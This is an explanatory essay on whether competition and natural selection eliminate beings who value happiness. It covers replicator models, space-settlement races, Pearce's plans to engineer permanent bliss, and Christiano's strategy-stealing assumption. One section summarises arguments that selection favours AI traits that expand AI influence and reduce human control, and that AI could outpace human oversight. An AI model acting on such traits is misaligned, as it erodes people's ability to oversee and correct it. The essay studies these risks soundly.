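The intelligence gives each result a utility, U(e, v). If it is altruistic, it counts good feelings in a system's favour and bad feelings against it. A pure replicator ignores *v* and looks only at efficiency. Since a system will receive many different inputs, the intelligence multiplies the utility for each input by the probability of that input, adds up the results and chooses the system with the highest total:

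E[U] = Σ P(i) × U(e(o|i, s, c), v(s|i)).

For example, suppose design A scores 100 for efficiency and −5 for valence, while design B scores 99 and +5. An altruist who adds the two scores gets 95 for A and 104 for B, and chooses B. A pure replicator chooses A and gets 1% more work out of the same resources. If that work produces offspring, and the same choice comes up in every generation, the altruist's lineage is the one that shrinks to 0.004%.

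Gómez-Emilsson concludes that evolution pushes intelligences to stop caring about the welfare of the systems they use if caring doesn't help them reproduce. The model also requires the kinder design to be less efficient at least sometimes, since otherwise the altruist and the replicator would make the same choices.

One way to save the altruists would be to reward them. In the example, a subsidy that raised their reproduction by about 1% would keep them at half the population. Gómez-Emilsson points out that such a reward leaves them open to attack from outside. If only one of two similar environments rewards altruism, the other may produce much more efficient inhabitants, who could eventually invade and destroy whatever provides the reward.

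Bostrom makes the same objection to any single country that tries to protect happy lives. Selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", between countries, and would favour those that put all their effort into growth. A country that expected this might abandon its policy long before anybody invaded. Alexander doubts that an authoritarian society could hold off competition for long, because it would face foreign civilisations without the same restraints. Both therefore look for a protector with no rivals.

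Gómez-Emilsson hopes instead to find environments that inherently reward altruism, so that a version without the reward either couldn't exist or would collapse before it produced any pure replicators. He gives no example of such an environment, and until somebody does, his model explains the danger much better than how to escape it.

### Hanson's settlement race

Space offers the most room to grow, but a race to settle it could favour the least restrained settlers. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. Each seed that survives the journey grows a colony, which launches more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, and that colonies are free to act on them. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them.

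Suppose a seed travels a distance *x*, and the time from one landing to the next is *T*. The lineage then advances at a speed of *x*/*T*. Let *G* be the average number of seeds from each colony that survive the journey. After enough time, Hanson argues, the lineages at the very front will be those that achieve

the greatest possible *x*/*T*, subject to G ≥ 1.

Suppose each colony at the front has two surviving seeds. A lineage could launch its seeds a little sooner or send them a little further, lose more of them on the way, and still pull ahead without dying out. Lineages that did this would become the new front. The process stops only when each colony leaves one surviving successor on average, because a lineage then has no spare seeds to lose in order to go faster. Colonists could also go faster by using the resources they devote to comfort.

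Hanson thinks the racers would leave some resources unused, much as a wildfire burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. If people who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, he thinks they would mostly try to catch up rather than settle down and build something lasting. He acknowledges that he hasn't properly modelled slower waves of settlers with quite different preferences, who might make better use of what the first wave left.

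In a later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) sees at least a 5% chance that these assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. This is a modest claim about a frontier, not a forecast for civilisation as a whole. He also doesn't think frontier life would have to be miserable. Colonists would have few luxuries, but they "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives", since hardship would seem normal to them.

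The race isn't inevitable either. Hanson thinks an agreement to go slowly could be enforced while the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, because later, richer expeditions could overtake anyone who broke it. Reprisals get harder as growth slows. Once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away and moving fast enough, nobody behind them can effectively threaten or reward them.

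The effect of selection also depends on how many stops settlers make. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances and so go through many generations, which gives selection plenty of time to work. If settlers crossed very long distances in single journeys, they would go through few generations, and competition might produce different strategies. In the earlier calculation, the lineage with a 1% disadvantage still has about 47% of the population after ten generations.

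### When selection would leave values alone

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that either of his scenarios is the default. Whether competition erodes a value depends on several conditions, and we can tell roughly how much each matters.

The first is heritable variation. If everyone cared about experience and passed this on perfectly, selection could not remove it. Bostrom doubts that even a society without copying errors could foresee every way that learning, growth and new combinations of mental abilities might change people's values. He also thinks that some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could. A few such people would be enough for selection to act on. If a lineage begins as one in a billion of the population and the others reproduce 1% less per generation, it makes up half the population after about 2,060 generations, or about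 40 years for software minds that copied themselves every week.

But imperfect inheritance can also protect a value. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the replicators' offspring turn out to care about experience, while the carers' own offspring always do. With the same 1% disadvantage, the carers' share levels off at 10% instead of falling to zero. Values that people keep rediscovering are therefore much harder to eliminate than values that are only inherited.

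The argument also requires that scarcity continue and that the faster lineage be able to take the resources it lacks. According to Hanson's later essay, even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself against invading seeds with far fewer resources than the attacker needs to send them, although long-range weapons might be harder to stop. If so, a happy colony could lose the race for new stars and still keep its own. Bostrom points out that less efficient beings, unlike plants competing for the same soil, can form alliances. If advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to a coalition, some of the happy ones might join the winning side and stay safe.

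Effective regulation would also stop the process. In the two-lineage example, a tax that reduced the faster lineage's offspring by 1% would keep both lineages' shares constant. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban on outsourcing because outsourcing would be useful for many tasks. The tax would have to apply to everyone who could compete, since untaxed competitors would otherwise displace the taxed ones.

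Some competitors might willingly agree to such rules. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that Alexander's essay doesn't adequately separate two problems. In the first, such as an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so a reliable agreement would help them both. In the second, an agent wants to expand as fast as possible for its own sake, so it loses nothing it cares about when everyone races and has no reason to stop. A pure replicator is much closer to the second case.

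The difference also limits a more hopeful reply to Alexander. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. A little unselfishness may well be enough to get people out of many traps. But it helps in the long run only if it survives selection, either because cooperative groups do better or because they can keep exploiters out.

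Finally, the argument assumes that competitors have a consistent ranking, with the purest replicator at the top. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness. A might beat B and B might beat C, while C beats A. He gives the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Without a single scale, several ways of life could persist, with none winning outright. But a happy society that lost to A, B and C would still disappear.

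### Selection among AI systems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to machines in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on his case. He argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, and that selection often favours selfish traits, meaning traits that expand the systems' influence at people's expense. An AI can be selfish in this sense without having selfish motives. For example, if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand, its behaviour counts as selfish because it reduces human control.

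People do much of the selecting among AI systems, as they do with farm animals, and they could choose systems that are easy to control. So the argument also requires that developers or their customers compete hard enough to choose performance over control when the two conflict.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that pressure could work across a whole society without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. Consumers can buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because their work is useful. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Even terrible regimes have needed people, which has given people some influence and eventually brought down regimes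 that couldn't meet basic human needs.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this dependence ends. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI takes only computing power. As people come to expect automation, they also invest less in learning the skills it will replace, which makes them easier to replace. Governments could also stop depending on their citizens if they live on taxes on AI profits, and they would then have little reason to listen to them. People might not be able to use the state to protect their economic position either, because companies that gain from AI can spend their growing wealth on influencing it.

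Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, which resemble Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even get richer, while their share of economic power shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Even if AI systems didn't reproduce, selection among companies and governments would be enough to drive this process, because those that resisted the pressure would lose out to those that gave in.

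*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh because such accounts assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could be wrong, since mass unemployment might cause a revolt or a financial crisis before machines could run the economy alone. The objection is weaker against relative disempowerment, because comfortable people have less reason to revolt.

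Carlsmith agrees that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive in almost every job, but he denies that human values must therefore lose out too. Parents can hire a security guard to protect their children, and the guard's work serves the parents' values. People might likewise own AI systems that defend them and earn money for them to spend on whatever they care about. This would require people to keep their property and keep real control of their AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could keep control, because AI systems may work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for anyone to oversee.

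An audience member at Carlsmith's talk objected that market competition usually rewards companies for giving people what they want, so competition between AI systems might do the same. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to whoever has money. Two AI systems that felt nothing could trade very efficiently, one to make more staples and the other to make more paper clips. Markets would keep serving people who care about experience only as long as those people could pay.

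## The proposal to make a positive state of consciousness stable

If markets serve whoever has money, as Carlsmith says, people could protect good experiences by being both happy and rich. Gómez-Emilsson and Pearce want to redesign human beings to feel good almost all the time and still be able to think, work and raise children. They would start with the brain, because they believe better circumstances rarely make anyone happy for long.

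*The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will eliminate suffering in all living things, including animals, over the next thousand years or so. Pearce wants to raise people's hedonic set-points far above today's highest levels, using better drugs until gene therapy is ready. People would still feel better at some times than at others, and these differences would guide their behaviour as pleasure and pain do now. Parents would spread the change by choosing their children's genes.

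In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) adds a design for a mind that rotates between several kinds of pleasure, and argues that such minds could earn enough to avoid being crowded out by pure replicators. "Wireheading" usually means electrically stimulating the brain's reward centres, but he uses it for any change to one's own reward system that aims at constant happiness.

For the proposal to work, a good state would have to be stable in four ways:

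- **In one brain.** A person's mood stays high for life.
- **In behaviour.** The happy person keeps eating, learning and working, and so stays alive and competent.
- **Across generations.** Their descendants are as happy as they are.
- **In a society.** Happy people keep their way of life even when some members or outsiders want something else.

A rat that stimulates its own reward centres until it starves has a stable mood and nothing else on this list.

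### Keeping one person's mood high

Gómez-Emilsson describes mood with a model that Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove published in 2011. The full version tracks valence together with arousal, meaning how energetic someone feels, and lets the set-point vary with the time of day. For valence alone, a simple version is

dx = θ(μ − x)dt + σdW.

Here *x* is the person's current mood, μ is their set-point, θ is how strongly mood returns to the set-point, and σ scales the random shocks *dW*. On average, the distance between mood and set-point shrinks in proportion to e^(−θt), so it halves every ln 2/θ units of time.

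Gómez-Emilsson gives no values for these numbers, so suppose the half-life is one day. A wonderful event that lifts someone four points above their usual mood leaves them two points up a day later and 0.03 points up after a week. If a treatment raises their set-point by one point, their mood climbs towards the new level and stays there. After just over a week, the treatment has done more good in total than the event.

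The distinction between the treadmill (θ in the model) and the set-point (μ) is central to *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*. Pearce sometimes writes that genetic engineering will dismantle the treadmill and sometimes that it will recalibrate it, but only recalibration would produce a stable mood. If θ were zero, nothing would bring people back down after good news or back up after bad news, and the shocks would accumulate. After a hundred days, someone whose ordinary mood swings were about one point would typically be about ten points from where they started, and they would be as likely to end up miserable as ecstatic.

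People with a high set-point can still have bad moments. Gómez-Emilsson wants people to always stay above hedonic zero, where an experience is neither good nor bad. If someone's set-point is one point above zero and their swings have a standard deviation of one point, they spend 16% of their time below zero. With a set-point of three, this falls to 0.13%, or about eight waking hours a year. Smaller swings would reduce that time further, but Pearce wants to keep some variation so that people can still tell what is going well or badly.

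Most pleasurable drugs push *x* and leave μ where it was, or lower it. Gómez-Emilsson describes two kinds of feedback that counteract these drugs. Tolerance makes each dose less effective, and withdrawal produces the opposite of the desired feeling. People who rely on stimulants end up with a long, low-level depression, and those who rely on calming drugs end up anxious. Antidepressants such as Prozac may soften the crash, but he says they do so by blunting intense pleasure too. He has more hope for ibogaine, a psychedelic from an African shrub, although it can cause fatal heart rhythms.

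Pearce blames much of the trouble with drugs such as nicotine and crack on how quickly they act. Smokers feel nicotine about seven seconds after inhaling, and he thinks crack would do far less harm if its rush arrived ten days late. He therefore favours drugs that slowly change the brain's receptors. His main example is iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium in the early 1950s. After a few weeks, many of them felt exceptionally happy. Pearce says that most of them hadn't been depressed before, that recovery from the disease didn't explain their euphoria, and that they didn't develop tolerance. But he gives no patient numbers and no comparison with patients who recovered without the drug.

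According to Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016), no drug licensed for depression reliably causes permanent bliss, although antidepressants may restore a lowered mood set-point or even raise it. Pearce expects a permanent change to require gene therapy that adds dopamine cells to the brain's reward circuits, weakens the feedback that restrains them, and strengthens some serotonin and opioid pathways. He calls his account a "hand-waving, cross-disciplinary romp", and he explains the changes he wants much better than how to make them safely.

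### Evidence that happiness can last

The best evidence that a high set-point is possible is that some people already seem to have one. Hyperthymic people are cheerful and energetic for most of their lives without the excesses of mania. Pearce thinks they are uncommon and that their temperament is partly genetic. In *SUPERINTELLIGENCE, SUPERLONGEVITY, and SUPERHAPPINESS*, he presents the most extreme of them as a genetic preview of a whole civilisation. But researchers usually use questionnaires to identify hyperthymia, and people who see everything in a good light may also rate themselves too favourably. The existence of a few healthy hyperthymic people also doesn't show that everyone could safely carry the same genes.

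Pearce says that lottery winners soon find their happiness fading. In a small but classic 1978 study of this, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their current happiness at 4.0 on average, the people who hadn't won at 3.8 and the paralysed people at 3.0. This supports Pearce's point about winners, but it doesn't show that people adapt to everything. The researchers also had no ratings from before the wins and accidents, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had changed.

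Frank Fujita and Ed Diener (2005) had much better data, from 3,608 Germans who rated their satisfaction with life every year for 17 years. About a quarter of them were significantly more or less satisfied in the last five years than in the first five. How people judge their lives can differ from how they feel from moment to moment, but these changes are further evidence that set-points can change.

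A raised set-point might not stay raised. Qualia Computing lists poor diet, careless drug use and severe long-term stress among the things that can lower one. Engineers would have to protect the new level from all of these. No one has an engineered set-point, so no study has followed such people.

Some evidence comes from Gómez-Emilsson's own analysis, between 2012 and 2014, of mood updates from hundreds of thousands of users of the social network Experience Project. Users chose from 176 words to describe how they felt. Those who chose "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in positive moods for unusually long, and so did those who gave religious or spiritual reasons for their mood. But users decided when to report, and people whose good moods last may be more likely to call themselves blessed. Gómez-Emilsson also doubts that spirituality would work for everyone.

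### Staying alive and competent

In an interview with What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?, Pearce says he learned about the brain's pleasure centres in his mid-teens. Because stimulating them produces no tolerance, he concluded that everyone could be perpetually happy. He later decided that people would also have to remain sensitive to information. Rats with electrodes in their reward centres will stimulate themselves for days and ignore food and sleep.

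The evidence from people comes from a few patients. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. At worst, she used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Gómez-Emilsson claims that people feel compelled to stimulate themselves when they are suffering but can hold off when they already feel good. This woman's case is consistent with his claim, but because she was in pain, it doesn't show whether people who already feel good can hold off.

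He thinks that any single kind of pleasure would cause trouble, and he distinguishes three:

- **Fast euphoria** comes from stimulants, exercise or the expectation of something great.
- **Slow euphoria** comes from opioids, relaxation or a hug.
- **Spiritual euphoria** concerns how people see "the big picture", and may come from philosophy, meditation or psychedelics.

Fast euphoria is the hardest to handle because it reinforces whatever the person is doing. People on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. They may also stop caring about their future selves, whereas a sober person might be saving to retire in 2059. Slow euphoria is less disruptive but tends to make people less productive, and intense spiritual states can leave them with bizarre beliefs.

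Pearce's solution is to keep what he calls gradients of bliss. If dinner with friends feels two points better than standing in the cold, and both then improve by ten points, people still have the same reason to go indoors. This works only if there is no limit to how good an experience can feel, since otherwise the best experiences would all feel about equally good. It also requires that a lesser pleasure can serve the same function as pain. Pearce suggests connecting the nerves that signal injury to brain cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbours. He points out that robots already avoid damage, presumably without feeling anything, but he concedes that some kinds of judgement or self-examination might need real unpleasantness.

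The closest human example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman. In 2019, Abdella Habib and colleagues reported that she was missing a piece of DNA in a region they called FAAH-OUT and carried a common variant of the neighbouring FAAH gene. This gene makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron had unusually high levels of anandamide in her blood. She needed hardly any pain relief after hand surgery and got the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires.

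She also reported memory lapses, and burns and cuts that she hadn't felt. Her long and fairly ordinary life suggests that a person can function with very little distress, but she is a single case and her mood is self-reported. Having almost no anxiety is also different from being blissful. An important difference from Pearce's design is that she lost much of the warning that pain gives and nothing replaced it.

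Gómez-Emilsson's design keeps negative feedback but redirects it. Each kind of euphoria would temporarily weaken a person's response to that kind and make another easier to reach. Fast euphoria would lead to spiritual euphoria, then to slow euphoria, and back to fast. He imagines a couple, Link and Leona, who work with great enthusiasm in the morning, spend the afternoon being creative and exploring strange states of mind, and relax completely at night. They would have no reason to stay in one state, because moving to the next would always feel better.

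He would also change how likely each emotion is to lead to another, and remove the unpleasant ones. Suppose that in any hour someone in a good mood has a 10% chance of slipping into a bad one, and someone in a bad mood has a 20% chance of recovering. They spend a third of their time in bad moods:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 33%.

Cutting the chance of slipping to 1% reduces this to about 5%. Only a chance of zero would eliminate bad moods entirely.

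Gómez-Emilsson suggests that evolution hasn't produced such minds because constant bliss and exploration would have used too many calories for our ancestors, whereas food is now plentiful. He gives no estimate of the calories. So far the design is a diagram of how the feelings should influence one another, and there is no known way to build it. He expects research on it to cost billions of dollars.

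### Passing the state on to children

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects parents' choice of genes to raise set-points and intelligence together over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He argues that even parents who care mainly about success would avoid genes for depression, because depressed children compete badly. Most parents might at first choose modest cheerfulness over bliss, and each generation's idea of normal mental health might then rise a little.

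If all parents chose children whose set-points averaged a tenth of a standard deviation higher than they otherwise would, the population average would rise by one standard deviation in ten generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years. If only half the population did this and the two halves intermarried freely, it would take twice as long.

Genetic changes also have side effects. Mice with extra copies of a gene for one brain receptor learn better but seem to feel more pain. Pearce imagines someone with the same change correcting the extra sensitivity to pain through SCN9A, a gene that regulates it, but he admits that such corrections would soon multiply. Proper trials in people would take decades.

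A harder problem is that some people would go on having children without choosing their genes. Suppose 90% of couples choose genes and have two children each, the other 10% don't choose and have three, and all the children do as their parents did. Couples who don't choose become the majority after six generations.

Pearce accepts that suffering would persist for as long as anyone reproduced in the old way. He expects such reproduction to end when people stop ageing, because the Earth would then fill up and societies would have to control births. He deliberately doesn't say how they would do so. However good the genetic engineering is, stability across generations thus depends on some authority that can regulate births almost everywhere. Such regulation is in tension with his promise that nobody will have to be happy against their will.

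The tools for raising set-points could also lower them, but Pearce thinks nobody would want to use them that way. He predicts that the change will happen once and never be reversed, because people who had experienced both ways of living would always prefer the happier one. Gómez-Emilsson says much less about inheritance. He hopes for a genetic treatment and insists that people should create only beings who will always be glad to exist, but he doesn't explain how to make later parents follow that rule.

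### Whether a society of happy people would last

Pearce argues that happy people are hard to control, contrary to what readers of *Brave New World* may expect, because low mood goes with submission and high mood with confidence. He says that drugs like Prozac raise an animal's rank in its group. Better mood may make a population harder to bully, but confident people can still disagree with each other, and some may want to dominate.

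Pearce accepts that people who did nothing but enjoy themselves would leave few children. People whose happiness still rose and fell in response to events could do better, and kindness could spread if parents chose genes for it. If happiness made people vulnerable, they would have a selfish reason to make everybody else happy and kind. That would protect them only if they could reach everyone who might harm them. Pearce describes his argument as "scenario-spinning, not true game-theoretic modelling".

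Gómez-Emilsson's answer is economic. He thinks exotic machines may be easier to stop than people who gradually turn themselves into pure replicators, perhaps by taking modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, so that they can earn as much as possible. Employers pay for clear thinking, and he knows of no drug that increases both clarity and spiritual euphoria. So he wants happy people to have a product of their own to sell: knowledge of how to produce valuable states of consciousness. He lists seven traits they would need:

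1. They always feel better than neutral.
2. They understand their physical and social surroundings well enough.
3. They can explore any known state of consciousness.
4. They can produce information that is useful to others.
5. They are free from unconscious bonds and protected against mind control.
6. They can get out of states that tend to trap people, such as loops of thought.
7. They can make others happier in ways those people didn't know were possible.

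These people would form groups that he calls Super-Shulgin Academies, after the chemist Alexander Shulgin, who made and tested many psychedelic drugs. He says a strategy lasts if it does well against other strong strategies and among its own kind, and resists rivals that exploit its weaknesses. For example, a population that always cooperates does well among its own kind until a few cheats appear and take over.

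The academies' members would help one another, so they would meet the second condition. They would try to meet the third by admitting only benevolent people and knowing so much about consciousness that nobody could outsmart them. But they would do well against other strategies only if the public bought their discoveries, and Gómez-Emilsson acknowledges that a society of pure replicators would have no use for them.

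The plan therefore guards against replicators only while plenty of customers care about how they feel. Gómez-Emilsson thinks they still do, because people enjoy films, music and sex more than a pure replicator would. He urges quick action in case this demand disappears. The academies might help preserve their own market if they made more people care about experience. But competition may be eroding the same preferences, and having something to sell does not protect against a rival that takes what it wants instead of trading for it. Gómez-Emilsson also assumes that minds like Link's and Leona's would be at least as productive as less happy ones.

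### What the proposal assumes

In *The Universal Plot*, Gómez-Emilsson lists seven background assumptions, which he says support one another and need to be accepted together. The practical proposal depends on some of them more than others.

The proposal requires valence to be real, and Gómez-Emilsson adds that valence depends on the structure of an experience. Exact measurement matters less at first, since doctors could try to raise human set-points guided only by questionnaires and observations of behaviour. But guaranteeing that someone never falls below zero valence would require knowing where zero is. Designers of a new kind of mind would also need to tell whether it felt bliss or only reported it. In 2012, Pearce held that digital computers feel nothing, which would exclude software minds from his programme.

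Another assumption is the pleasure principle, the claim that people act to feel better or avoid feeling worse even when they think they have other reasons. On this view, someone who says that ice cream is great is really moved by how they feel when they eat it. Raising a set-point doesn't depend on this principle, but the principle provides much of the support for Pearce's prediction that people will choose happiness and never go back.

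A reply to Pearce, *If Psychological Hedonism Is True*, takes the principle to mean that nobody can choose something they dislike over something they like, so anyone who seems to do so must have felt differently about the result when they decided. If this explains every apparent exception, we can't use the principle to predict what parents will choose. They might expect to feel better about a hard-working child than a blissful one.

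The proposal does not require open individualism, the view that all consciousness belongs to a single subject. Gómez-Emilsson says that whether the view is true matters less here than the fact that people can experience it as true. He hopes that members of the academies who see others as themselves will be less inclined to exploit them. Other motives for kindness might work just as well, and a cheat could pretend to hold the belief.

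### Objections to bliss as the goal

Some people doubt that permanent happiness makes sense, because happiness needs unhappiness for contrast. Pearce replies that people who have been depressed all their lives still suffer, even though they have no happy memories for comparison. Others expect that permanent happiness would bore them. He answers that boredom is an unpleasant state produced by natural selection, so people could remove it like any other.

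The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a deeper worry with his imagined experience machine, which could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Hedonists about well-being believe that only pleasure is good for anyone, so, as Crisp explains in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, they must judge a life on the machine by its pleasure alone, as they would any other life. Many people think a real life would be better than one on the machine even if both were equally pleasant.

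An article from the Rotman Institute of Philosophy gives two of Nozick's reasons for not plugging into an experience machine: we want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, and the machine would confine us to a reality that people had made. The article also considers the view that illusion only reduces an experience's value. If it reduced that value by a quarter, a simulated life would need a third more pleasure to be as good as a real one. Someone with this view might still plug in if the machine were pleasant enough, while someone who thought reality essential would refuse however pleasant it was.

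Pearce replies that it makes little sense to call some happiness "false", because all our feelings depend on chemistry. This doesn't answer Nozick, whose concern was whether people are really doing what they think they are doing. Pearce's better reply is that a person with a higher set-point could still live in the real world, have real friends and discover real facts, so a wise Socrates could be happy too. The objection then applies much more to electrodes and simulated lives than to gradients of bliss.

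People may also value things other than pleasure. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* argues against the idea that pleasure is all anyone wants, using a variant of the machine that gives people extreme pleasure for the rest of a very long life. Pearce replies that his programme doesn't depend on hedonism or utilitarianism, and that happier people could still pursue art, knowledge and friendship, perhaps with more energy than before. He makes the same distinction in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, first published in 1999. Its 2026 edition quotes the Dalai Lama as saying he would be the first patient for a riskless electrode that removed negative emotions without impairing his intelligence or critical mind.

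This answers people who value something that happiness could leave intact. It is less convincing to people who think that a painful feeling is sometimes the right one. Pearce says that if someone's friend suffered a terrible injury, the friend would be less happy than before but wouldn't suffer, and the other person would remain ecstatic and work harder to help than anyone does today. Critics who think that love sometimes requires grief would not accept this extra help as a substitute for it.

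His claim that nobody would ever go back has a similar weakness. He compares us to a child who knows the mechanics of love or sex but not what they are like, and says that people who had known real bliss would find losing it unbearable. But they might find it just as unbearable to leave a state that felt wonderful even if they had lost something important by entering it, so their refusal to go back wouldn't show that the theory of well-being behind it was correct.

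## The case that good values need not lose to rivals

Gómez-Emilsson thinks pure replicators have an advantage because they put no resources into making the world better. Someone who cares about happiness could remove most of that advantage by competing just as a replicator would until there was nothing left to compete for, and only then devoting the resources they had won to good lives.

Carl Shulman makes this case for space settlement in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that land, build more probes and launch them.

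A Eudaimonian probe has to carry one extra instruction, to start producing good lives once the race is over. Any such probe already needs an AI, star maps and a vast library of technology. Shulman guesses that the instruction might add a billionth to the stored data and slow the probe by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a distance light covers in less than four days. Luck would matter far more, since a meteorite could delay either side by longer than that.

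Distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach, so the race between probes has to stop after a few billion light-years. In an endless universe, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive, because the gap would keep growing until the faster probes surrounded the slower ones. The recurring disadvantage that ruined the slower lineage in the earlier calculation would be tiny in this race and wouldn't have time to build up.

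One reader of Shulman's post agreed that patient settlers could get much of what the race left unburned, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another pointed out that that much self-control should be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human. A third doubted that anyone would pay for happy lives they would never see. But the first launches would need a huge effort, and people might be even less excited about probes that only made more probes.

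### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to competition between people and AI. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI that doesn't share their goals controls 1%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, no group should do worse than the AI, so humans would keep about 99% of the total.

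This works only if the humans can match whatever the AI does. Christiano therefore assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a corresponding strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. For example, an AI working for humans could make the same investments as its rival and put the profits in a different bank account. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later how to use their influence, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

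The name comes from a mathematical proof that, in some games, the second player has no guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use the same plan with an extra move. Christiano's assumption is also about whether an equally good plan exists. It doesn't mean that anyone should wait to see what a rival does and then imitate it, which would fail in a conflict decided by the first strike.

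Some strategies favor whichever side has the more common values. For example, an agent might do well by preferring to work with others who share its values, and its rivals can do equally well this way only if their values are at least as common. This is a disadvantage for a small group such as Gómez-Emilsson's academies, which would start out surrounded by people with other priorities.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build very capable AI without learning to align it. If all such AI wanted paperclips, building it would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else. He also worries that some values might be easier to build institutions around, and that AI systems with simple, explicit goals might form efficient coalitions more easily than people do.

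The last item on his list is that people want things other than influence over the distant future. If the AI invests all of its 1% in gaining influence and humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%

of the total investment. Christiano expects this to be a one-time loss, and says that a majority might recover some of it by taxing savers. Anyone who wants people to be happy during the race, and not just after it, has to bear this cost. If they have to bear it again in every generation, it becomes the kind of disadvantage that selection can act on.

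Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as people keep looking for ways it could fail. He adds that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority, which is a better option than copying it.

### Racing against a paperclip maximiser and a locust

In Carlsmith's security guard example above, the guard provides the labour, but the parents direct it, and they do so because they value their children. Two agents with completely different values can therefore use identical labour.

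Suppose 1,000 galaxies lie in a line. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, starts from one end. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips, starts from the other. Both travel at the same speed and use up 1% of each galaxy to reach the next, so an observer could not tell them apart until they meet in the middle. Each then has 500 galaxies, with 495 galaxies' worth of resources left. The utilitarian uses its share to make happy lives, and the paperclip maximiser uses its share to make paperclips.

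In place of the paperclip maximiser, the utilitarian could face a competitor that burns each galaxy completely to reach the next one 1% faster. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like", because they favour growth and consumption for their own sake. The locust gets about 502.5 galaxies and the utilitarian about 497.5, of which it can still use 492.5. If the utilitarian copied the locust, it would win 500 galaxies, about 2.5 more than before, but would have nothing left in any of them to use for what it values.

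In this example the utilitarian can safely refuse to copy the locust only because the two start at opposite ends. If they started together, the locust would reach every new galaxy first and the utilitarian might get nothing. Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as this increased what they could eventually spend on good lives, and would stop as the unclaimed space ran out. They could still have a lot left, because if galaxies are spread evenly through a sphere, 27% of them are in the outermost tenth of its radius. But most of the universe's capacity for happy lives would be gone, and the Eudaimonians would still have to defend their share.

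### Which races an agreement could end

A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser might also burn galaxies if each feared the other would get ahead. But both would rather have the galaxies intact, so a reliable agreement would help both, as in the arms race described earlier. Carlsmith calls competition that leaves everyone worse off "negative-sum". He is fairly optimistic about ending it, because better technology may make it easier for rivals to trust each other's promises.

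The locust wouldn't sign, because it wants to burn galaxies. It also loves building weapons, so the utilitarian can't avoid an arms race by negotiating either. Carlsmith thinks showing restraint in the hope that a locust will reciprocate is like trying to cooperate with a leopard. In this case, good values have an inherent disadvantage, and the strategy-stealing assumption fails.

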